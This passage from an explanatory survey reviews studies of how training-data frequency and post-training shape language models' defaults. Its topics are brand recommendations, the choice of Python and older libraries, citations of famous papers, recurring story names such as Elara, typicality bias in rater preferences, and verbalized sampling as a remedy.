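The models in these name studies date from 2018 to 2019, except for the older word2vec, and none had the post-training that chatbots now get. A current chatbot would be much less likely to continue "Donald is a" with an insult, because its developers have usually trained it to be even-handed about politicians. This training would change how it describes politicians, but not necessarily how readily it names them.

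### An experiment that would separate count from tone

To separate the effect of how often a product is mentioned from the effect of whether the mentions are good or bad, researchers would need to control both. They could invent a face cream, Tarvelle, that no model could already have learned about. They would then train several copies of a model on the same text, adding 10,000 mentions of Tarvelle to the text for some copies and 1,000 for others. At each count, nine in ten mentions would be favourable for one copy and nine in ten would be hostile for another. One more copy would be trained on the text with no mentions added.

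The favourable and hostile mentions would have to match in other respects, such as how many different pages they appear on and how often the words "face cream" are nearby. Complaints tend to be about refunds and rashes, so without matching, a difference between the copies might come from topic rather than tone. The researchers should also repeat the experiment with several invented names and swap them between conditions, as Zajonc did with his Turkish-looking words, because some names sound nicer than others.

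They would then measure how likely each copy is to produce the name after a neutral opening, such as "Face creams on sale in pharmacies include", and after requests for the best cream and for one to avoid. In a separate test, they would supply the name and rate the tone of what the model writes about it. The results of the naming tests could be summarised as

log odds of the name = a + b log n + c t + d t log n,

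where n is the number of mentions and t is 1 for mostly favourable text and −1 for mostly hostile text. As in the experiment with the photographs, tone could shift the whole line (c) or change its slope (d).

Suppose b is 0.8 and d is 0.3 for requests for the best cream. Ten times as many favourable mentions would then multiply the odds that the model recommends Tarvelle by 10^1.1, or about 13. Ten times as many hostile mentions would still help Tarvelle, but less, multiplying the odds by 10^0.5, or about 3. If d were larger than b, more hostile mentions would make a recommendation less likely. If c and d were both zero for the neutral opening, the tone of the mentions would not affect how often Tarvelle came up there.

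No published study appears to have run this experiment, although researchers have most of the tools. In their work on overshadowing, Zhang and colleagues trained existing models further on invented facts and controlled how often each type appeared. Their approach would take less compute than training from scratch. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* tracks how many times each country has appeared in OLMo 2's training data at every saved stage of training, but it does not count praise and criticism separately. *LMEnt* supplies training text with labelled entity mentions and encourages researchers to alter them and observe what models learn. It suggests replacing pronouns and descriptions with names, but researchers could also change the tone of the surrounding sentences.

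The researchers would also need to repeat the measurements after post-training. People who rate a chatbot's answers may mark it down for recommending a product with a bad reputation, so hostile mentions that helped Tarvelle in the pretrained model might count against it in the finished chatbot.

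## Effects on recommendations of brands, code and research papers

Chu and Hou tested how a brand's familiarity affects chatbot recommendations. For four kinds of skincare product, they made lists of ten products, each with one real brand and nine invented ones, such as HydraSync Therapy and SkinCrafters Pro. Every product in a list had the same ingredients, price, rating and number of reviews. They then asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to pick one product for a 25-year-old programmer with oily skin.

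The real brand won all 670 trials, in English and in Chinese. A model that ignored the names would have picked it about 67 times. This strongly supports the fallback claim if "frequent" only means "known". It is weaker evidence about frequency itself, because an invented brand is completely unknown to a model, not just rare, while a real name lets the model draw on whatever it has learned about the brand's products, endorsements and reputation. Chu and Hou did not try to separate these influences.

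The real brand was probably a sensible choice here. The list gave no reason to pick any of the others, and a shopper has some reason to prefer a company that other people have bought from.

### What it takes for an unknown brand to win

Chu and Hou then had the models choose between one real and one invented brand. The models chose the real brand only 3 percent of the time when the invented one had clearly better specifications, but about 97 percent of the time when the two were equally good or equally bad. This result contradicts the override claim, at least when the difference in quality is large.

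Small differences mattered too. With identical products, the invented brand won 6 percent of the rating trials, and with a lead of 0.1 stars it won 64.3 percent. Chu and Hou drew a straight line between these two results to estimate the lead at which it would win half the time:

0.1 × (50 − 6.0) / (64.3 − 6.0) = 0.075 stars.

The experiment included no leads between 0 and 0.1 stars, so the exact figure is a guess. It is also an average across models that behaved very differently. With a lead of 0.1 stars, the invented brand won 92 percent of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 83 percent with Gemini, but only 22 percent with Claude. Larger leads raised Claude's figure until it levelled off at about 42 percent, so no lead tested was enough for the invented brand to win half the time with Claude.

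It is debatable whether Claude was wrong to stay with the established brand. The standard product description gave each cream 5,000 reviews. If individual ratings vary by about one star, a gap of 0.1 between two such averages is five times its standard error, so it would not be due to chance. But the gap is small, and a cautious shopper might accept it to get a brand with a history.

In another experiment, Chu and Hou had the models rank ten products while varying the specifications, brand and list position. Specifications explained 82.4 percent of the variance in rank, position 6.5 percent and brand 1.2 percent. The brand figure is low because it averages over all specification levels, and brand made a large difference only at the medium level. There, a real brand had an average rank of 1.5 and an invented one 5.6. Products with high specifications came first under any brand, and those with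 low specifications came last or nearly last.

False information can displace a known brand. When Chu and Hou kept the products identical but added a made-up clinical trial with 120 participants to the invented brand's description, the invented brand won 73 percent of the time. They estimated that the claim was worth as much as 0.17 stars. Warnings of limited stock raised the brand's win rate to only 12 percent.

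Since every rival was invented, the models might have been avoiding unknown names instead of favouring a famous one. Chu and Hou argue against this because such small advantages were enough to overcome the effect. This rules out a strong aversion to unknown names, but a mild one would produce the same results. The sunscreen results suggest that being known matters more than being a favourite. When asked in Chinese for their top five sunscreens, the models named EltaMD at most 20 percent of the time, yet it won every Chinese trial against the invented sunscreens.

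### Known names and better-known names

A proper test needs real brands that differ in fame. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, ran one with 24 shopping questions in Italian. For each question, they took five product pages from real brands' websites and had four models rank them, with web search switched off. They then changed only the names on one of the pages. For running shoes, they took an ASICS page and made versions with the names of Nike, which Italians search for on Google more often than ASICS; Mizuno, which they search for less often; and Kervino, a fictional brand.

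The table shows how many places higher the page ranked under each name than under the invented brand, averaged over 24 questions and four models.

| Names on the page | Places gained, out of five pages |
|---|---|
| Original brand, real product name | 0.44 |
| Original brand, invented product name | 0.30 |
| Better-known brand, invented product name | 0.24 |
| Less-known brand, invented product name | 0.19 |

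A less-known real brand ranked clearly above an invented one. The better-known and less-known real brands differed by only 0.05 places, which could easily be chance, even though the gaps in fame were large. One question about cheap perfumes, for example, involved Zara and Berdoues, a perfume house. Italians searched for Zara about 38,000 times as often as for Berdoues, though many of them were presumably looking for clothes.

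This is evidence for a familiarity bias, an advantage of any known name over an unknown one. It doesn't show what would happen to a real brand that the models barely know, because a model had already mentioned even the less-known brands in answer to the same question.

Chu and Hou's products were identical except for their names, so the models could choose only by name, and one name won 670 times out of 670. Monaco and colleagues' pages described different products in full, which gave the models other reasons to prefer one, so the advantage of 0.44 places seems modest by comparison. It is still much larger than the effect of rewriting a page to be clearer or more authoritative without adding facts, which moved the page by only about 0.02 places.

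### When the model supplies the names

Most shoppers ask a chatbot an open question and leave it to come up with the brands, rather than giving it five product pages to choose from. In a separate audit, Monaco and colleagues put 80 such open questions about sport, fashion and beauty, insurance and travel to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity Sonar. They asked each question without a description of the shopper and with each of three descriptions. In each case, they asked it ten times with web search on and ten times with it off, for a total of 19,200 answers.

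More popular brands did appear more often here. Monaco and colleagues measured popularity by monthly Google searches in Italy and sorted the brands into fifths. With web search on, the engines mentioned and cited brands in the most popular fifth 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. An answer counted as citing a brand if it linked to the brand's own website. In absolute terms, a brand that people searched for ten times as often appeared in only about 0.9 more answers out of 100.

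Web search hardly changed this. The figure was 0.87 answers with search off and 0.89 with it on. One possible reason is that the model writes its own search queries. In the travel questions, GPT-5.5's first search already included the names of 45 percent of the brands it mentioned from the most popular fifth, compared with 7 percent of those from the least popular fifth. But web pages may also be biased towards popular brands. When GPT-5.5 searched, 95.5 percent of the brands it mentioned appeared in at least one page it had found, so a mention could have come from the page, from training or from both. Gemini searched in only 44 percent of the calls where search was available.

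A different kind of search can remove the advantage entirely. In a small test by Chu and Hou, software gave the models only the five product descriptions, out of ten, whose vectors were closest to the shopper's request. The real brand's description usually ranked eighth or ninth. Without competing marketing claims, it never reached the top five, so the models never recommended the brand.

Monaco and colleagues did not measure the quality of the products, so it is hard to say how much of the pattern is bias. An insurer may be popular because it offers good cover, or because it sells the kind of policy the question is about. Even an engine that ranked every product correctly might mention popular brands more often.

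### Large brands that models leave out

The audit included only brands that at least one engine had mentioned five times or more, so it cannot show which brands the engines ignore. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Malthouse, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead used lists of competitors drawn mainly from market data, covering cordless drills, hiking jackets, coffee makers, cat food and boat cruises. Six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each answered the same short request 40 times per category, without web search, naming up to five brands each time.

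Many large brands never appeared in the 240 lists for their category. Craftsman and Black+Decker were missing from the drills, L.L.Bean and Eddie Bauer from the hiking jackets, and Braun and Philips from the coffee makers. These absences are weak evidence against a popularity bias, because a list of five exaggerates small differences. DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi took all five places in every list of drills, so Craftsman would score zero whether it was a close sixth or a distant twentieth.

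To measure prominence, Malthouse and colleagues used the mean reciprocal rank,

MRR = (1/n) Σⱼ 1/r(j),

where r(j) is the brand's place in list j and a list without the brand counts as zero. A brand that comes second in half of the lists and is absent from the rest scores 0.25.

They compared these scores with brand salience, a survey measure from the research company Kantar of how readily shoppers think of a brand. The two seemed only loosely related. Carnival and Royal Caribbean had the highest salience among cruise lines and were prominent in the lists. But Disney Cruise Line scored only 0.015 despite a salience of 111, while Viking was prominent with a salience of 70. For drills and jackets, the models tended to favour premium brands.

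Google search interest was a better predictor than salience, although the two were not tested in the same way. Across 82 brands, search interest had a correlation of 0.63 with the square root of MRR, and it remained the strongest predictor in a model that also included advertising, news coverage, online conversation and Wikipedia page views. Malthouse and colleagues did not include salience in that model. They judged it from charts, and Kantar had measured it only for leading brands.

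They also searched for each brand together with its product, such as "hiking jacket", to avoid counting unrelated uses of the name. This may partly explain why search interest did better. Braun is famous, but many people know it for shavers, and a person can know L.L.Bean well without thinking of hiking jackets. Merullo and colleagues also found, in their work on facts, that how often two things appeared together mattered more than how often either appeared alone.

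The models recommended some previously missing brands when prompts described the shopper's needs. Prompts about weekend projects or school trips, which named no brand, raised Craftsman from 0 to 35 percent of lists and L.L.Bean from 0 to 5 percent. When the prompts borrowed wording from the brands' own marketing, the figures rose to 81 and 88 percent. The models had evidently learned what both brands stood for, so a lack of information does not explain the earlier omissions.

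These percentages are hard to generalise. Malthouse and colleagues describe the needs-based prompts in one place as part of a standard set of 100, and in another as handwritten for these two brands. If they were handwritten, the 35 percent would partly reflect how well the writer had tailored them to Craftsman. Prompts that use marketing language give an even bigger hint, since paraphrasing a brand's slogan comes close to naming the brand.

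### Why the brand results differ

The results are consistent if naming a brand and judging it are different tasks. When a model answers an open question, it has to produce a name itself, and it is more likely to produce one that often followed similar text in its training data. In a ranking task, the prompt supplies all the names, so an obscure brand doesn't have this disadvantage. The ranking then depends on what the model has learned about each brand, and it may have learned enough about Mizuno to rate it about as highly as Nike.

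Monaco and colleagues' work comes closest to testing this account, because their ranking experiment used questions from their audit. Popularity had a clear effect when the models supplied the brand names, but no clear effect when the names came from the pages. With only 24 questions, though, the ranking experiment could have missed a small advantage for the better-known brand.

Specific information weakened the default in all three studies, but by very different amounts. Descriptions of the shopper's budget and experience reduced the effect of popularity in the audit by 9 to 18 percent, though one of the three reductions could be due to chance. A better rating reversed the models' choice in most of Chu and Hou's trials. Ratings compare the products directly, while a tight budget helps only if the model also has information about which brands are cheap.

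None of these researchers counted how often the brands appeared in training text. Google searches measure what people look up, which is only a stand-in for what they write, and Monaco and colleagues counted searches in only one country. Wikipedia page views, another stand-in, added almost nothing to Malthouse and colleagues' predictions once search interest was included. Chatbot recommendations may also increase searches, since many people who are told to buy a DeWalt drill will look it up on Google.

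### Python where other languages run faster

In programming, it is easier to tell when a popular choice is a poor one. Python programs are easy to write but usually run more slowly than those in C, C++ or Rust. Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, had eight models write the first code for five projects that need speed or close control of the computer. The projects included a trading platform that must react with very little delay and a library for running many tasks in parallel. Each model attempted each project 100 times.

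Python was the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. JavaScript came next with 8, and no model used Rust. For the trading platform, six of the eight models wrote Python in at least 96 percent of their attempts, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly used Java.

When the researchers asked the models to rank the best languages for each project, the top recommendation matched the language the model had used most in only 7 of the 40 cases. Some lists left out Python. The models could therefore match a project's requirements to a suitable language when asked about languages, but often failed to do so when writing code. This supports the override claim more strongly than a poor choice alone would, because it makes ignorance a less likely explanation.

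It is less clear that training frequency caused the models' preference for Python. Twist and colleagues point out that Python has not historically been the most used language. It did not have the most contributors on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, until 2024. Models trained on an even sample of that code should have used a more balanced mix of languages than these models did. The researchers suspect that the models' developers favoured Python when they chose the training text, or encouraged it in post-training.

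Another possibility is that Python is especially common in text that most resembles a chatbot conversation, such as tutorials that answer a question in plain English with a short program. If so, Python's share of all code would be the wrong thing to count, just as total mentions seem to be for the number 42. Nobody outside the companies can check this for most of the models.

Python may also have been a reasonable first choice. The prompt asked for initial code, and many teams write a quick version in Python before rewriting the slow parts. Small models such as Llama 3.2 3B may write better Python than Rust. Twist and colleagues did not compare the programs' speed or check whether the same models could write working versions in a faster language.

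They found a similar pattern in libraries, which are packages of ready-made code. Across 525 Python tasks that did not name the libraries in the reference solution, each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries. NumPy, a popular library for numerical work, appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use it. The prompt told the models to use an external library, but variants of the prompt gave similar results. A solution that differs from the reference isn't necessarily worse, although an unneeded library is one more thing to install and keep secure.

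The models also preferred older libraries. For a web server, they used Flask, released in 2010, in 88 percent of answers and FastAPI, released in 2018, in 9 percent, although FastAPI had been gaining users faster. Faster growth does not show that a library is better. Older libraries have also had more time to accumulate mentions, tutorials and bug fixes, so the effects of age, frequency and reliability are hard to separate.

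All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so today's coding systems may behave differently. Twist and colleagues mention early evidence that coding agents, which work inside existing projects, use a wider range of libraries.

### Citations to famous papers

In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences on language technology and removed one sentence with citations at a time. They gave six models the sentences before and after each gap and had them write a replacement and suggest as many papers as the original had cited. This allowed a direct comparison of human and model citations across almost 64,000 gaps.

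The papers that models suggested were cited 1.3 to 4.5 times as often as those that people chose for the same kind of citation, depending on the model. The difference was largest when the citing sentence used a paper to support a claim. It was much smaller when the sentence disagreed with a paper or presented it as a rival method. In those cases, two of the models chose papers that were cited less often than the human choices.

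Two features of the comparison probably exaggerate the models' bias toward famous papers. Older papers have had more time to collect citations, and the models suggested older papers, partly because the newest ones were not in their training data. The researchers also dropped the references they could not match to a real publication, which made up 18 to 60 percent of the total, depending on the model. When they checked samples of the dropped references from two models, most were fabricated or had a garbled title. A model is more likely to reproduce a title correctly if the title appeared often in its training data, so the remaining references would tend to be to famous papers even if the model had cited obscure ones equally often before the filtering.

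Personal ties also make the human citations an imperfect standard for comparison. People cited their own work or a direct co-author's in 7 to 10 percent of cases, while the models suggested such work in at most 1.6 percent. Some less famous papers were in the human lists because the citing authors knew the people who wrote them. Liu and colleagues compared the papers' age, fame and authorship, but not how well each one suited the sentence, so they cannot say whose choices were better.

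Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, reports an even larger gap. Ten models suggested references in four fields where the typical paper has 50 to 100 citations. The median confirmed reference had between 359 and about 1,130, depending on the model. But the prompts asked for "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" references, so a model that followed them should choose highly cited papers. Liu and colleagues' prompts made no such request, so their smaller figures are better evidence of a default.

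When a model recommends a popular paper, the paper is more likely to exist. Naser could not confirm 27 percent of the models' references on artificial intelligence, a field with a great deal of freely available text, compared with 50 percent in structural engineering. Titles that three or more models suggested matched a real publication 96 percent of the time, but titles that only one model suggested did so 17 percent of the time. Pushing a model towards less famous papers could therefore make it invent more of them, unless it can look them up. The right default depends on whether a researcher wants a real paper or an overlooked one.

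### How recommendations could shape later models

The names a model recommends can end up in the text used to train later models. A shopper who buys a cream on a chatbot's advice may review it, a programmer may publish code that uses Flask, and a scientist may cite the paper that a model suggested. If the next model's training data includes these texts, popular names appear in it even more often. Monaco and colleagues warn of a "rich-get-richer" dynamic for brands, and Twist and colleagues warn of a similar loop for programming languages.

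Whether such a loop would run away depends on two things, which a simple calculation can illustrate. Suppose there are only two brands, and the famous one has a share s of the mentions in the training text. The model exaggerates this share when it makes recommendations, in the same way that a temperature of 0.5 sharpens probabilities:

r(s) = s² / (s² + (1 − s)²).

Suppose also that a fifth of the next training text repeats the model's recommendations and the rest is what people write for their own reasons. If h is the famous brand's share of that independent writing, its new share is

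s(next) = 0.8 × h + 0.2 × r(s).

If s starts at 60 percent, the model recommends the famous brand 69 percent of the time. If h stays at 60 percent, s rises to about 63 percent and stops. If people write about whatever is already common, so that h always equals the current s, then s reaches 86 percent after ten rounds and keeps rising towards 100 percent, which is an attractor in the strict sense. If the model did not exaggerate, so that r(s) equalled s, then s would stay at 60 percent in both cases.

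The numbers are invented, but they show what researchers would need to measure. The first link, from popularity to recommendations, has the most evidence. Monaco and colleagues found a correlation for brands, and Liu and colleagues found one for papers. These correlations do not show that a model exaggerates popularity. Showing that would require comparing a brand's share of recommendations with its share of the training text, which these studies did not do.

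The link from recommendations to what people write is almost entirely inferred, because none of the studies followed shoppers, programmers or scientists to see what they did with the advice. Twist and colleagues cite research showing that activity on public question-and-answer sites fell after the release of ChatGPT. If that reflects a wider decline in independent writing, it would weaken the part of the calculation that holds the share steady. The drop in activity does not show that the remaining text has become less varied.

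The best evidence for the last step, in which new training text changes a model's answers, is still the overshadowing experiments of Zhang and colleagues. In those experiments, answers that were more common in the training text also appeared more often where they were wrong. Developers filter duplicates and low-quality pages out of real training text, unlike the invented facts in the experiments, and they could also filter out model-written text.

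The loop does not have to start with a famous brand. The hub songs in music recommendation show that software can keep suggesting an item that was never popular, which could make it popular. Malthouse and colleagues' results for drills suggest that a loop might favour premium brands over the ones most people own.

Companies will also react, which could weaken or strengthen models' preference for well-known brands. When one of nine invented skincare brands added a fabricated clinical trial to its description, the real brand's share of recommendations fell from 100 to 20 percent. When all nine did so, the claim no longer set any of them apart, and the real brand's share recovered to 94 percent. But invented brands without the claim never won a recommendation once a competitor had it, so each company would have a reason to keep making it. The web would then fill with similar claims, and models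 might return to recommending brands that are common in their training data.

When a company replaces one model with another, some brands will gain or lose recommendations overnight without having changed their products. Researchers could use these shifts to test directly whether recommendations affect a brand's sales and mentions. They would record the shifts, follow the brands over the next year, and compare them with similar brands whose recommendations stayed the same. They would have to leave out brands that were already in the news, since the new model's recommendations may reflect a trend that had already started.

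## Defaults that training-data frequency does not explain

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) found that four language models, when told only to write a story, used very different names from those that appear in many stories. Training frequency therefore does not explain which names these models fall back on. Hamilton and Mimno gave each model five versions of the request "Write a story", 1,000 times each, producing 20,000 stories in total. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a version of OLMo 3 with 7 billion parameters.

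Of these stories, 88.3 percent contained at least one of 11 words. The words are three names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven occupations such as "keeper" and "clockmaker", and "lighthouse", which appeared in 51.2 percent of the stories. More than half of Claude's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

Some of the 11 words, such as "baker" and "mayor", are ordinary enough to appear in many human stories too, but the names are harder to explain. "Elias" occurred 2,428 times per million words in the generated stories and 2.7 times per million in a collection of recent English novels. In the fiction OLMo 3 was trained on, the rate was 4.0 per million in the pretraining data and 52.7 in the post-training data.

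### Following the words through OLMo's training

The four models differ greatly, which their averages don't show. "Elias" appears mainly in Gemini's stories, at 10,752 occurrences per million words, compared with 9 in Claude's. "Mara" appears mainly in GPT's stories and "Elara" mainly in OLMo's. Hamilton and Mimno could examine the training text of only one model, OLMo, so the fairest comparison is between that text and OLMo's stories. The table gives occurrences per million words.

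| Word | Pretraining fiction | Post-training fiction | OLMo's stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |
| Elias | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
| Mara | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 |
| lighthouse | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 |
| mayor | 16.1 | 27.4 | 272 |

The three names' order by pretraining frequency is the reverse of their order in OLMo's stories, while their order by post-training frequency matches, though three names would match by chance one time in six. Post-training frequency does not explain how often OLMo uses each word. "Elara" is 61 times as common in OLMo's stories as in its post-training fiction, while "Mara" is only four times as common. "Mayor" is nearly three times as common as "lighthouse" in the post-training fiction, but a seventh as common in what OLMo writes.

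OLMo's post-training had three main stages: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, and reinforcement learning from rewards. Hamilton and Mimno found that 3.0 percent of the stories in the fine-tuning data contained at least one of the 11 words, compared with 8.0 percent in the DPO data and 10.9 percent in the reinforcement-learning data. Across all three stages, about 3,000 of 78,958 stories did, or just under 4 percent.

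The rising percentages describe the training data at each stage, not OLMo's output after it. For the DPO pairs, the researchers counted only the chosen answers. If "Elara" was just as common in the rejected answers, this stage would have done little to make OLMo favour the name. Generating stories with the versions of OLMo saved after each stage would show when the names became defaults.

So Hamilton and Mimno can say where these words probably appeared often enough for OLMo to learn to favor them, but not why so few stories had so much influence. They speculate that post-training teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, both of which are common in the post-training stories. Nobody has tested this explanation, but the effect could be large. If a model learned to avoid nine-tenths of the stories it was trained on, and the 3,000 were all in the remaining tenth, their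 share would rise from 4 percent of all the stories to about 40 percent of those that remained.

OLMo may also have picked up the names from other models. Several of its post-training sources are labeled with the names of language models, such as DeepSeek's R1, which suggests that those models wrote some of the text. This would still not explain where the other models got the names.

The later paper *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) describes the OLMo result as an "end-to-end attribution" of the pattern to its source documents. This overstates the result, because showing that the 3,000 stories caused the pattern would require removing them, repeating the post-training and checking whether the name Elara disappeared.

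### Popular names and invented ones

Mozo Quesada and colleagues studied names in 44,782 stories by 20 models in English, Spanish, French and German. Each story had to include five given objects, so the models had more to work with than "Write a story". To measure repetition, the researchers used the collision probability, the chance that two characters picked at random have the same name:

C = Σᵢ c(i)(c(i) − 1) / (N(N − 1)),

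where c(i) is the number of characters with name i and N is the total number of characters. It averaged 7.3 percent, which is what one would get if a model had only about 14 names and used them equally often.

In English, Spanish and German, none of the five most frequent names in the stories was among the five most popular in the birth registers. French was the exception, with Leo at the top of both lists. But Leo made up 16.6 percent of the characters and 0.7 percent of the births, so popularity may explain why Leo was the default but not why it was so dominant. Birth registers do not measure how often a name appears in text, so this is weaker evidence about training frequency than the OLMo counts.

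The researchers also gave each model a list of its 20 most-used names and told it not to use them. Several models then settled on new unusual names, whereas models choosing by frequency might be expected to use the next most common ones. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, used "Hemlock" 44 times. In the English stories, the share of characters whose names appear anywhere in the US register fell from 52 to 20 percent. However, a list of banned names may suggest to a model that the user wants something unusual.

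Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this a balloon effect, because banning some names makes others more common. The ban still removed most of the repetition. In the 19 models that regularly named their characters, the collision probability fell from about 7 percent to under 2 percent. Neither a vague instruction to avoid clichéd names nor switching on a model's reasoning mode had a clear effect.

### How raters can sharpen a default

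The people whose preferences guide post-training may prefer text that sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and argue that it is a major cause of mode collapse, the concentration of a model's outputs on a few answers where many would do. (This is not the group that studied overshadowing.)

In their account, the reward r for an answer y depends partly on how good the answer is and partly on how likely the pretrained model finds it:

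r(y) = g(y) + α log p(y).

Here g(y) is the answer's real merit, p(y) is its probability under the pretrained model, and α is the strength of the bias. Tuning looks for new probabilities q that earn a high average reward without moving too far from p. It maximises

Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) log(q(y)/p(y)),

where a larger β holds the model closer to its starting point. To find the maximum, take the derivative with respect to each q(y), subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. This gives

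log q(y) = log p(y) + r(y)/β + constant,

so q(y) is proportional to p(y) × exp(r(y)/β). Now substitute the formula for the reward. The bias term becomes exp((α/β) log p(y)), which is just p(y) to the power α/β, and the result is

q(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(g(y)/β).

Whenever α is above zero, the power is above 1. Among equally good answers, this has the same effect as lowering the temperature, except that the sharpening is part of the model, so a user cannot undo it by setting the temperature back to 1.

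Suppose a pretrained model names a heroine Sarah 50 percent of the time, Clara 30 percent and Elara 20 percent. Suppose also that the three names are equally good and that raters don't care much which one is used. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.3, each probability is raised to the power of 3, giving 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 78 percent for Sarah, 17 for Clara and 5 for Elara. If β is only 0.1, the power is 7 and Sarah's share rises to 97 percent.

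Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a set of rated responses. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness score, but people still tended to give a higher helpfulness rating to the one with the higher probability under a pretrained model. The estimates of α were 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another, both far from zero.

This is decent evidence that raters reward typical text, though their preference may not all be bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more predictable. The estimates use the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer, so one cannot put 0.57 directly into the formula to predict how far a particular model will collapse.

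### Why this does not produce Elara

Raising probabilities to a power above 1 never changes their order. In the example, Sarah started ahead and its lead grew, while Elara fell from 20 to 5 percent. Typicality bias can therefore explain how a common answer becomes the only answer, but not, by itself, how a rare name overtakes a common one.

Elara could overtake Sarah only if raters liked the name for some reason other than typicality. Without typicality bias, Elara would need a merit advantage of β × log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.27 when β is 0.3. With the bias, it would need three times that advantage.

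One way round this is to suppose that supervised fine-tuning had already put Elara in front. But then it matters what raters find typical. The formula uses p both for the model's starting point and for the text that raters find familiar, and these could differ. Suppose fine-tuning has reversed the odds to 50 percent for Elara, 30 for Clara and 20 for Sarah, while raters still find Sarah the most typical and Elara the least, in the original proportions. The new probabilities are then proportional to

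Elara: 0.50 × 0.20² = 0.020
Clara: 0.30 × 0.30² = 0.027
Sarah: 0.20 × 0.50² = 0.050,

and Sarah is back in the lead with 52 percent. Typicality bias would strengthen Elara's lead only if raters, or the software that stands in for them, had come to regard Elara as a typical name for this kind of story. That isn't absurd. What counts is the name's probability in the story at hand, and a gentle tale about an old lighthouse may call for a different name from an average piece of web fiction. Measuring it would require counting names in similar stories.

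### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Post-training can narrow a model's choices even when the prompt specifies how often each option should appear. For example, when given five options, GPT-4o always picked the one with a target probability of 40 percent. Jang and colleagues also compared pretrained models with their tuned versions. They measured error as total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the target and actual probabilities. If the target is 70 percent A and 30 percent B, a model that always says A has an error of 0.3.

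Tuning raised the average error over five targets from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. The pretrained models were not good samplers either, and all three failed on both uneven five-way targets. In OLMo 2, the error rose at every stage, from 0.24 after pretraining to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning.

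More training in general does not seem to be the cause. A version of Qwen2.5 with trillions of extra tokens of pretraining, but no instruction tuning, had an error of 0.17. The researchers also took the difference between the weights of a tuned model and its pretrained version, and added varying amounts of it to the pretrained weights. The error grew with the amount added, and adding 125 percent made sampling worse than in the released model. These comparisons used only small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in today's largest models is less certain.

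The answers these models settle on need not be common in training text. GPT-4o always chose A when Jang and colleagues told it to choose A 70 percent of the time, and always chose B when they swapped the percentages. The prompt determined which option the model favoured, but the model chose that option more often than instructed.

In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5 percent of the time, and it gave heads a probability of 67.8 percent. This looks like override, since the model kept favoring heads despite the prompt. Frequency may well be involved, because English speakers say "heads or tails" in that order, but the researchers did not look for the source of the preference.

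### Asking for several answers at once

GPT-4o could describe these distributions but could not sample from them. Its error was 0.03 when it listed the probabilities and at least 0.43 when it drew one answer at a time, whatever extra instructions Jang and colleagues added. Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy, verbalized sampling, that uses this ability to describe distributions. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities instead of asking for one joke.

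The idea is that the model still gives its most typical response, but for the new request that response is a varied list. In creative writing, the method produced outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from a direct request and raised human evaluation scores by 25.7 percent. It recovered about two-thirds of the pretrained model's diversity, and larger models benefited more.

One of their tests also fits the view that defaults come from frequency. Models asked to name a US state kept answering California or Texas. But when the researchers asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a probability for every state and averaged ten answers, the result closely matched how often each state appears in RedPajama, a public collection of web text (KL divergence 0.12). The model seems to have retained the frequencies from pretraining, with post-training exaggerating the most common answers. However, RedPajama is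 only a stand-in for Claude's training text, and states that are mentioned often also tend to have more people, so the model could have been estimating prominence in some other way.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues had models write stories with blanks in place of character names, then suggest five sets of names with probabilities. Software then drew one set. This alone cut the collision probability from 7.3 to 0.8 percent. Also keeping a running count of names and rejecting those that had come up too often cut it to 0.4 percent, but this used more than three times the usual number of tokens per story.

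The running count matters because a model that starts afresh each time cannot detect that it is repeating itself. When one Qwen model wrote 209 stories without the count, Elara remained the most common name throughout, at 9 to 12 percent of the characters. The name soon disappeared when the model was given the count.

The probabilities in verbalized sampling may be unnecessary when the aim is just variety. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original verbalized-sampling prompt with a plain request for all the answers to a simple question. Within the first 100 answers, GPT-4o reached 78 percent coverage with verbalized sampling and 93 percent with the plain request. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters reached 89 and 92 percent. However, coverage does not measure whether answers come up in the right proportions, which is the purpose of the probabilities.

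### Training the variety back in

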